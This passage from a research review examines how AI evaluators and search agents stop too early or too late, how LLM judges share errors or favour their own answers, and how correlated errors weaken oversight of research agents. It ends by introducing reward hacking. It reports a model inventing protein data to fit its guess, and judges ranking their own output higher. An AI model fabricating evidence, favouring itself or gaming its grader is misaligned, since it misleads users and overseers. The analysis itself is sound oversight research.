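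Agents that work with files instead of the web also stop early. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents update software documentation and examined 1,267 of their edits. In 33.1 percent, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1 percent, it had edited the first page that seemed relevant and left other affected pages out of date.

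In *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 103 research tasks written by experts, an agent treated an empty search as disproof. The task asked for mutations in the gene RNLS that are linked to amyloid deposits in the brain, and for their frequency in the Amish population. The agent tried keyword searches, found no direct match on the first page of results and reported that it could find no evidence of any such mutations. It could have searched a catalogue of genetic studies for the condition and then looked for the gene. An evaluator that stopped searching at the same point would reject a true claim.

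That is one example, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often it happens. Systems that searched more also scored higher on their tasks, but many of them were specialised research agents, which differ from ordinary models in other ways.

Another of their examples shows that searching can turn up the right evidence without improving the answer. The task was to name a drug's target protein, which has 604 amino acids. A model without search answered correctly, but the model with search guessed a different protein, found that it has about 1,956 amino acids, and then invented a 604-amino-acid version to make its guess fit.

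Agents can also keep searching for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool and could make it return irrelevant paragraphs. Each question came with its own collection of ten paragraphs, and the agent had up to eight actions to answer it. The agents called 97 to 100 percent of the irrelevant results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer no more than 7 percent of the questions.

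Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When forced to answer, it was right on 114. The smaller models started answering once they knew their budget, but mostly on the last permitted action. With the budget doubled to 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth to answer, searched about twice as much and got no more answers right.

A change of settings could make the same model stop too early. When the tool failed, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 percent of questions with its reasoning mode on and 11 percent with it off. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model still answered before seeing any real result on 47 percent of questions. In both settings, its judgement of the evidence had little to do with when it stopped. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 among the models tested linked its stopping to its judgement of the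 evidence, and only partly.

These results are compatible with *DRNoise*, where GPT-5.4 searched less once it found a false page containing an answer. The broken tool never returned an answer, so the agents kept searching. An evaluator may therefore be most likely to stop too early when it finds a page that repeats the claim, although neither study tested this.

Standard training on examples can teach a model to stop for the wrong reason. In *CaRT*, Liu and colleagues trained small models to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. Before training, the model rarely stopped, however much it had learned about the patient. After standard training, it stopped more often as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said.

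The researchers then trained the model on pairs of nearly identical conversations that ended with different questions. In each pair, the model should stop in the conversation where the last answer made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and continue in the one where it revealed nothing decisive. On 102 test conversations, this training raised the share of correct decisions from 57 to 85 percent. Also training the model to write out its reasons lowered the share to 66 percent, but improved results on the study's main measures. The researchers tested the method on medical dialogues and mathematics, not on web searches.

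### Errors that more searching could not fix

The evidence on evaluators points partly the other way. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces evidence through an automatic fact-checker to find where its verdicts go wrong. The fact-checker searches a fixed collection instead of the live web, selects up to eight passages, and gives them to a judge model, which chooses a verdict. Validation rules then change the verdict to "not enough information" if the judge's reply doesn't properly support it.

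The test used 293 claims. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two sets of claims based on Wikipedia, and 100 came from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. One small model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, controlled the searches and judged the evidence.

The first condition was designed to expose the errors that remain after a successful search. Evidence was easy to find because the collections held only passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. A single search gave the judge all of this evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Four methods that let the system search again took two to nine times as many model calls and did not improve accuracy, which was expected because there was almost nothing left to find.

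The system got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, and for 56 of those the judge had the complete evidence. In 34 cases, the annotators had labelled the claim true or false but the system answered "not enough information". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of these 34, although anyone who saw only the verdicts would probably blame the search.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge declined to decide. In the other 18, it reached a verdict but a validation rule removed it. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly this, and the judge reasoned that the claim was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported this verdict, the rule changed it to "not enough information".

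Another rule was meant to check claims about what somebody had said. It removed a correct refutation of a claim about when a Wisconsin county's first coronavirus case "had been declared", apparently because the claim contained the word "declared". In total, this rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 real-world claims from 71 to 65.

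Some of the judge's refusals are defensible. It did not reject the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film when a passage called it science fiction, since a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fake news site. The annotators counted that as refutation, but the judge did not, because the passages contained nothing about the event itself. A developer could change either outcome without more searching by telling the judge which inferences to accept.

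Other models had the same problem. The researchers gave ten judges from eight model families the same passages for each claim. Each judge answered "not enough information" on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had labelled true or false, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so least often. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten judges gave this answer. The researchers did not check whether the passages in this test were sufficient, so some of these answers may have been right.

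This fits the earlier results from AJ-Bench, where judges often misread accurate evidence, and from GPT-Researcher, which gained nothing from a larger search budget.

### When the evidence is hard to find

For the second condition, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones. Each method now searched 20.8 million passages for the Wikipedia claims and 55 million passages from archived web pages for the real-world claims. The table gives each method's accuracy in the small collections and then in the full ones.

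| Search method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 81% → 62% | 74% → 57% | 65% → 36% | About 1 |
| Search again if a fact is missing | 81% → 65% | 69% → 56% | 65% → 34% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| List questions and search for each | 81% → 63% | 70% → 57% | 64% → 37% | About 4.6 |
| Agent chooses its own searches | 80% → 66% | 67% → 52% | 65% → 42% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

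With one search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and the more elaborate methods recovered at most a small part of that loss. Most differences between the methods are too small to interpret, because repeating the single-search test changed its accuracy by two to five points. In a later run with more consistent computing conditions, searching again for a missing fact raised accuracy by one to four points but used more than twice as many model calls.

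The agent's six-point lead on AVeriTeC is the best sign that extra searching may help when evidence is hard to find. But the uncertainty range runs from a 3-point loss to a 15-point gain. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66 percent on these claims. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than a single search.

The Wikipedia results also show why a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the search failed. On the 128 claims with evidence, the single-search system gave 101 correct verdicts whether it searched the small collections or the full one. Almost all of the loss was on the 65 claims annotators had labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. With all of Wikipedia available, the system found pages on the right subject and usually judged these claims true or false.

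This could be the mistake of accepting pages too readily, made on a large scale. But the researchers did not check whether the new verdicts were justified, and some may be correct even though they contradict the annotators' labels.

The agent also lost some of the evidence it found. It found complete evidence for 98 of the 128 claims but passed it to the judge for only 85. A single search delivered complete evidence for 109.

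By contrast, there were only six real-world claims for which a single search gave the judge passages from every page the annotators had cited. For 60 of the 99 claims with cited pages, at least one of those pages wasn't in the collection. The next table shows where the evidence went missing for each error the single-search system made, excluding claims with no evidence to find.

| Errors after one search | Small collections | Full collections |
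|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence passed on, wrong final verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Better searching of the same collection could directly address 28 of the 90 errors in the last column. Another 37 involved evidence missing from the collection, though an evaluator might find some of it on the live web. Fixing the 20 errors with complete evidence would require better judgement or better rules.

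These counts don't prove what caused each error, since the system could have reached the right verdict from other pages. The last category is also less informative in the full collections, because a real-world claim counted as having complete evidence if the judge received any passage from each cited page, even if it wasn't the relevant one.

The study doesn't show whether a stronger evaluator would benefit from more searching, because it tested the search methods only with the small model. A larger model may plan its searches better. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system. Most of the claims are short statements about one fact, whereas a sentence in a research report may combine findings from several papers.

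Pavlíček and colleagues cite two studies of fact-checkers that search the web. One, FIRE, found that forcing extra searches raised costs without improving accuracy, and that small models kept sending nearly identical queries. In the other, a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims from FEVER. Extra searching may therefore help with some types of claims and not others.

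### Deciding in advance what is enough

One way to prevent premature stopping is to specify the necessary evidence before searching. Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Early*, built this into a Salesforce research system that prepares reports for sales meetings. For each part of the report, an agent first lists what it must find, then searches until it has that information. To describe a customer's organisation, for example, it may need the relevant teams, the main roles, who reports to whom and who makes decisions.

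The researchers tested the system on ten customers with and without these conditions. Without them, public web searches fell from 327 to 224, and the share of questions that received a detailed, practically useful answer fell from 82.1 to 73.7 percent.

This is good evidence that the agents had been stopping too early for the task, but the conditions also told them what to look for, which may account for part of the gain. The scoring measured how specific and useful the answers were, so an answer could score well even with a wrong name or date. Choubey and colleagues tested only their own research system, not an evaluator.

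An evaluator could use the same approach. For the Danish insulation claim, it might require the trial's own results, the number of homes and the exact quantity that fell by 30 percent. Five pages repeating the 30 percent figure would not be enough. It could also list places to search before giving up, such as the university's website and a database of scientific papers. If it still found nothing, its verdict should be Unknown. In *DRNoise*, a similar requirement to cite two underlying records greatly reduced the number of false answers.

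But someone has to choose suitable conditions. If the evaluator writes its own and none of them covers whether the 30 percent refers to gas or money, it can satisfy every condition and still accept the error.

Another option is to have the model estimate how much of the relevant information it has found. *SeekerGym* (2026) tests this with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 survey papers, where the researchers can measure completeness directly. The models' estimates were imperfect, but they became usable as stopping signals after conformal calibration. This statistical correction uses the errors in past estimates to turn a new estimate into a range that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. An evaluator on the open web would need similar practice cases with known answers, and the correction might not hold for very different topics.

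### Stopping rules outside the model

Software can also decide when an agent must stop searching. In the experiment with the failing search tool, Zhang and colleagues added a rule that an agent could only answer after five useless results in a row. Agents followed the rule partly or not at all when it was just part of their instructions. When software enforced it, success rose for nearly every model, and larger budgets no longer delayed the agents' answers.

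The same test on 292 FEVER claims raised the agents' success rate by 13 to 20 points, averaged over conditions in which the tool worked, failed or recovered. However, half of these claims were true and half false, so a guess had an even chance of being right. A browsing evaluator should not replace missing evidence with a guess from memory, so the rule should lead it to return a verdict of Unknown or switch to another search engine.

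An outside program can also make an agent continue. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, point out that instructions in a prompt can't restart an agent once it has stopped. When the agent reaches a decision point, their program sends a summary of the evidence to a second model and can then send the agent back to work.

The test task was to improve a formula that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. In one run, the program rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try more combinations, but the agent still kept the original formula. In another, the program blocked the agent from stopping at a candidate whose improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. These two cases show that an outside program can force more work, but not that the work produces better answers. The agent and the second model both ran on GPT-5.5,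 so they might agree too easily on what counts as enough.

FIRE's results suggest that when an outside program demands another search, it should name the missing fact and require a new query, since repeated queries seldom help. It also needs to check whether the evidence is really missing. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording which evidence reached the judge, the judge's own verdict and the final verdict after any rules are applied. In the Danish example, such a record would show that the evaluator had already retrieved the trial's paper, so the first step would be to reread it and find out what had fallen by 30 percent.

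## How often are different models wrong about the same things?

A second evaluator can correct the first only where the first is wrong and the second is right. Two evaluators that are each right 90 percent of the time might share none of their mistakes or all of them, and if they share all of them, the second adds nothing. Their accuracy scores are the same in both cases, so researchers measure correlated errors separately by testing whether two systems are wrong on the same items more often than would happen by chance given their error rates.

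Most of the evidence comes from tests without web search, in which LLMs act as judges or answer multiple-choice questions. It shows how many mistakes models share before they read the same search results.

### Measuring shared mistakes

The first audit round in *DeepFact* is a good worked example because the right answers are known and one of the two checkers, the agent SmolAgents, could browse the web. SmolAgents and the PhD students had each judged the same 143 hidden test claims, of which 120 were false and 23 true.

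| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 64 | 23 |
| Student wrong | 40 | 16 |

Of the 143 claims, the students were wrong on 56 and the agent on 39. Both were wrong on 16, compared with the 15.3 (56 × 39 / 143) expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

The correlation coefficient for two yes/no outcomes, φ (phi), puts this comparison on a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. If the two checkers have error rates a and b, and both are wrong on a share c of the items, then

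φ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

For the students and the agent, φ is about 0.02. With 143 claims, the uncertainty range is roughly −0.14 to 0.19, and it should be somewhat wider because there were only five students. The mix of claims could also distort the result. If both checkers had made all their mistakes on the 120 false claims, chance alone would have produced about 18 shared mistakes, slightly more than the actual 16.

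The students and the agent made nearly independent mistakes, but the audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both got wrong.

φ only records whether each answer is right or wrong. On a multiple-choice question, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so researchers often count how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. That measure doesn't work for verdicts of "supported" or "unsupported". There is only one wrong answer to give, so two mistaken evaluators always agree.

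Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an older measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on 82 percent of items, because both are usually right. If each is right half the time, they will agree on half the items. The formula removes this expected agreement so that pairs of strong models can be compared with pairs of weak ones. The students and the agent agreed on 55.9 percent of claims, where 54.9 percent was expected, so k is also about 0.02.

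The measure that Goel and colleagues propose, CAPA, refines this in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice. For each question, observed agreement is the sum over the options of one model's probability times the other's. If the models assign average probabilities p and q to the correct option, and each question has m options, the expected agreement is

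pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (m − 1)

The last term assumes all wrong options are equally tempting. On real exams, some wrong answers attract almost everyone, so agreement above this baseline partly reflects how the questions were written.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, using exam answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

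With other factors held constant, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate between models only slightly, by about 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 points on Helm. Pairs of accurate models also made particularly similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

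They then tested what this does to grading. They took the most accurate model from each company as a judge, used its answers as the answer key, and marked the other models against it. A model then gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong:

inflation = share of items with the same wrong answer − share where only the model is right

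Suppose that on 100 questions the judge is right on 80 and a weaker model on 60, and that both are right on 55. Both are wrong on 15. The model loses five points because the judge rejects the five correct answers that only the model found. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the judge also accepts five wrong answers, and the model's score stays at the correct 60. If they match 60 percent of the time, as on Helm, the judge accepts nine wrong answers and the score rises to 64.

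In the actual test, every judge tended to inflate the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Each judge also marked down stronger models, because it couldn't give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues used more realistic judges, which read each model's written answers and decided from their own knowledge whether they were correct. They tested nine judges on 39 models, using 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by CAPA. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 marked 71 percent of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers correct, but only 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model scored higher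 on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41).

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. This is worrying for anyone hoping the next generation of evaluators will catch what the current one misses. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining "errors" may come from questions whose answer key is wrong. If two models both answer such a question correctly, CAPA counts it as a shared mistake.

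### Nine judges, about two votes

Evaluators often compensate for unreliable judges by using several and taking a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli measured how much this helps, using nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. This task is similar to deciding whether a cited passage supports a claim. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

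The effective number of judges comes from a formula used in survey sampling. With n judges and an average correlation r between their errors,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging the verdicts of n judges whose errors are uncorrelated divides the variance of the random error by n. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation r, averaging works only as well as it would with n / (1 + (n − 1)r) uncorrelated judges. Nine judges count as nine when r = 0, about 2.1 (9 / 4.2) when r = 0.4, and one when r = 1. At r = 0.4, adding more judges of the same kind would help very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or 2.5.

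Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective judges. The number of effective judges was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar datasets, and 1.99 when the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

The judges' errors coincide partly because some items are harder than others, so the result does not mean that seven of the nine were redundant. To compare the models with people, Kohli drew ten of the hundred human labels at random for each item, so these simulated people could not influence one another or share a blind spot beyond the item's difficulty. The formula still makes the ten equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlations on the same datasets were 0.33 to 0.39, so difficulty explains some of the overlap in their errors, but probably less than half.

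The effective number also doesn't measure the panel's accuracy. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items in the main test, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli's simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94 percent. On the other two sentence datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, identifying the best judge requires some correct answers to test the judges on.

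All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1 percent. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02 percent of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges, except for one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

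The same correlation would have made the *DeepFact* audit less useful. If φ had been 0.39 instead of 0.02, the students and the agent would have shared about 27 mistakes instead of 16. If the students had still handled the remaining disagreements as well as they did, their accuracy would have risen to about 75 percent instead of 80 percent.

### A different kind of judge, wrong in the same places

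Perhaps the models in such panels are too similar in design. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model reads a submission and a rubric and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing text or showing any reasoning. The researchers compared the two with three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

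One comparison covered each decision model's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets of graded ratings, or 84 items per model. The three LLM judges had made exactly the same mistake in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0 percent) on Jev's items, and in 86.5 percent of their verdicts on the Decider's.

The baseline for these figures accounts for coincidental agreement, since judges that all tend to mark harshly will often give the same low mark. The researchers looked up how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong mark to other items with the same criterion and the same correct mark. From this, they predicted that the judges would repeat 50.3 percent of Jev's mistakes and 47.9 percent of the Decider's. More expensive LLM judges repeated the mistakes nearly as often as in the figures above, at 94.8 and 79.8 percent.

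Shared blind spots probably explain only part of this. When a human label is wrong, judges that all give the right answer will look confidently mistaken. In the datasets with several human raters per item, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. They may also have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. The Decider is also less different from the other judges than its output suggests, since Perplexity built it from a Qwen language model and trained it partly on labels from an OpenAI model. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

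Still, the practical result is the same whatever the cause. In a simulation, the decision model kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to an LLM judge. This saved money, but with the inexpensive LLM judges it never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight. When the decision model was confident but wrong, the LLM judge would usually have been wrong too.

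### Three judges with few mistakes in common

In RuVerBench, by contrast, different models seem to make mostly different mistakes. A judge in this benchmark decides whether a research report meets one requirement of a rubric. Peng and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, and their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Peng and colleagues conclude that the judges' failures come more from the individual models than from the difficulty of the requirements.

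They do not define "overlap". The most natural reading is the number of mistakes two judges share, divided by the number that either makes. Accurate judges make few mistakes, so even a small overlap can be well above chance. The table uses this definition for RuVerBench, the nine-judge panel and the *DeepFact* audit. The two chance figures for RuVerBench are estimated from the judges' balanced accuracy, and the panel's overlap from its average error rate and correlation.

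| | Average error rate | Overlap by chance | Actual overlap | Correlation (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench, research reports | 7% | 4% | 16% | 0.23 |
| RuVerBench, coding | 13% | 7% | 21% | 0.25 |
| Nine-judge panel, main test | 32% | 19% | 42% | 0.39 |
| *DeepFact*, student and agent | 33% | 19% | 20% | 0.02 |

As a share of the total, the three judges had about four times as many mistakes in common on research reports as chance would produce. The *DeepFact* pair had a higher overlap, but chance would explain almost all of it. So the 16.1 percent is evidence of fairly low correlation, but not of independence.

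If "overlap" instead means the share of one judge's mistakes that another judge also makes, chance would give about 7 percent and the correlation would be about 0.09. Depending on the definition, the three judges are equivalent to between 2.1 and 2.5 independent ones. Nine judges with correlations in this range would be equivalent to three to five, which is still more than two.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the remaining gap. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements and had people settle every disagreement about the labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people gave the same label, Kohli's panel had 2.67 effective judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.30, much closer to the RuVerBench estimate.

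The judges in RuVerBench also differed in strictness. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini often accepted partial answers, while Claude was strict about factual and formatting details. A lenient judge typically passes requirements that the report failed to meet, while a strict judge rejects requirements that it met, so their typical mistakes can't overlap. Because GPT-5.4 and Gemini were both lenient, they may share more mistakes than the average suggests. The models were also newer than Kohli's, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

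Using one judge several times is a poor substitute for using different judges. Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge the same coding requirements up to nine times. It was usually right on about 80 percent of them, and majority voting made it almost always right. On the other 20 percent it was usually wrong, so voting lowered its accuracy from 10.5 percent with one vote to 4.4 percent with five.

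In all these comparisons except *DeepFact*, the judges received the material they needed or relied on what they already knew. Browsing could make their errors less similar if each finds different evidence, or more similar if they all find the same misleading page. The *DeepFact* figure is encouraging, but it compares a browsing agent with people, so it doesn't show how often two browsing agents, or an evaluator and the research agent it grades, would be wrong about the same things.

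### Favouritism is a separate problem

When a judge model scores related models' answers too generously, people often call it self-preference, but this can have two causes. One is shared error, where the judge accepts a mistake regardless of who wrote it, because it has learned the same falsehood or misreads the evidence in the same way. The other is favouritism, where the judge scores an answer higher because of which model wrote it or because it reads like the judge's own writing. Rewriting the answer in another style might remove favouritism, but it would not remove shared errors.

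In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, models related to the judge gained entirely from shared mistakes. Favouritism can't explain the gain, because the researchers only compared recorded answers and the judges never saw the other models' answers. Judges that read the text they grade could be affected by both shared mistakes and favouritism.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

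Every judge ranks the same answers, so this measure of self-preference does not credit a model for writing better ones. The Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, which seldom won, but they still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Removing the scoring rubric made almost no difference. Revealing which model wrote each answer lowered self-preference only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so the usual precaution of hiding names does very little.

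Ansari and colleagues also found that answers from the judge's own model family had an average advantage of 1.27 places. That average includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't show that other models in the family benefit too.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor other models from their own family, using four older open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge assessed its own text. The obvious method, checking whether a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to those of other families, mostly measured how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. By that method, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi looked fair.

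The researchers then compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. By this measure, all four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Familiarity may explain much of this advantage. On average, each word or part of a word was about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own family as in other answers, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. The judges were also inconsistent, picking a different winner in 55.4 percent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

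*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that models strongly preferred text written by models, but found no additional preference for their own. The study reanalyses an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general appeal would predict, with an uncertainty range from −0.8 to 4.6 points.

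This result is informative because the test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of five points, but it can't rule out a premium of two or three points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, showed no sign of favouring each other, though one pair is very weak evidence.

Żatuchin also applied the test to an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one passage from a search and another written by a model. The premium for the model's own text was 14.8 points in that experiment. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model writes to answer a question also contains the answer the model would give without it. A model that relies on that passage may do so because the facts match its own answer, rather than because it favours its own prose.

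That distinction could reconcile most of these results. The product descriptions gave the same facts in different words, and models' preference for their own descriptions was too small to detect. Answers to the doctors' questions could differ in content. A model that treats a certain drug as the best first treatment will recommend it, and will then rank answers recommending it more highly. Keeping the answer fixed, as Ansari and colleagues did, removes differences in quality but not differences in what the models treat as correct. Their review by physicians was incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether the models that wrote the answers or the outside judges were closer to the truth.

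If this is right, much of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers is the same problem as shared error. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and tasks, and the predictability result suggests that wording also matters. A preference for familiar wording is probably a minor problem when an evaluator checks facts one at a time. It matters more when the evaluator scores a whole report for quality or ranks several reports.

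*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter when scores are close. Nine models each carried out 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service. Three judges, who weren't shown the models' names, scored the results after opening an average of four of the files each run produced. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 8.04 out of 10, and Claude Opus 5 was 0.42 points behind.

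GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and a judge, and it gave Claude Opus 5 a score 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. Some of that gap arises because it was the strictest judge overall, and it could also have caught real faults that the others missed. Still, both other judges put Claude Opus 5 first, including Qwen3.8-Max, the only judge that wasn't also a contestant. The rest of the ranking was almost the same across judges. Brueckner and colleagues treat first place as unresolved.

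## What do shared errors do to the oversight of open-ended research?

Suppose a research agent writes a report with 300 claims, 10 percent of them false, and a browsing evaluator misjudges 20 percent of all claims. The evaluator makes 60 mistakes, and the number of false claims it accepts depends on which claims it misjudges.

A false claim passes only if the agent and the evaluator are both wrong about it. With a as the agent's error rate and b as the evaluator's, rearranging the earlier formula for φ, the correlation between their errors, gives the share of claims that both get wrong:

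c = ab + φ √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here ab is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. If the errors are independent, φ is zero and c is 0.02, so 6 of the 30 false claims pass. If φ is 0.4, about the average that Kohli measured between LLM judges, c is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.068, and about 20 pass.

| Correlation | False claims passed (of 30) | True claims rejected (of 270) | Evaluator's accuracy | Share of all claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
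|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0 | 60 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| 0 | 6 | 54 | 80% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 47 | 80% | 79% | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 84% | 8.1% |
| 0.67 | 30 | 30 | 80% | 90% | 11.1% |

The top and bottom rows show the lowest and highest correlations possible at these error rates. Accuracy stays at 80 percent in every row because a higher correlation only replaces one kind of mistake with the other. An evaluator with 80 percent accuracy could therefore catch every false claim in this report or none of them.

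Shared errors raise a report's score even though they make the evaluation less reliable. An evaluator with independent errors accepts 74 percent of the claims, while one whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 accepts 84 percent. Without an answer key, the higher acceptance rate makes the report look better.

Shared errors are also missing from the list of flagged claims that a human reviewer sees. With independent errors, the evaluator flags 78 claims, and 24 of them are false. At a correlation of 0.4, it flags 49, and about 10 are false. A reviewer who checks only the flagged claims has less work in the second case but never sees the other 20 false ones. Rechecking some of the accepted claims would help, but a random sample of 20 would have about an 18 percent chance of containing no false claims. The reviewer also has to recognise false claims when checking them, and the PhD students in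 *DeepFact* accepted more than a quarter of the planted false claims.

A better agent doesn't necessarily make the evaluator more useful. Dividing c by a gives the share of false claims that pass:

b + φ √(b(1 − b)(1 − a) / a)

In the example, the evaluator passes 68 percent of the agent's false claims. If the agent's error rate halves to 5 percent while b and φ stay the same, that share rises to 90 percent. The reader is better off because about 13 false claims pass instead of 20, but the evaluator now catches hardly any of the agent's errors. In practice, φ would probably change as the agent improved, and it could rise or fall.

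A positive φ is not enough to identify its cause. In this setting, φ is positive whenever the evaluator accepts false claims more often than it rejects true ones. That can happen because it reads the same misleading pages as the agent, or because it accepts nearly everything. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly everything, and was much less accurate than DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 on DeepFact-Bench, where about 39 percent of the claims are unsupported. If each system kept its error rates on a report with only 30 false claims in 300, GPT-Researcher would be more accurate, at about 91 percent against 87, but it would pass 23 of the false claims, while DeepFact-Eval would pass 7.

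### When the evaluator trains the agent

The calculation treats the agent's errors as fixed, but they change once developers use the evaluator's verdicts to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model learns to raise its score without doing the task any better.

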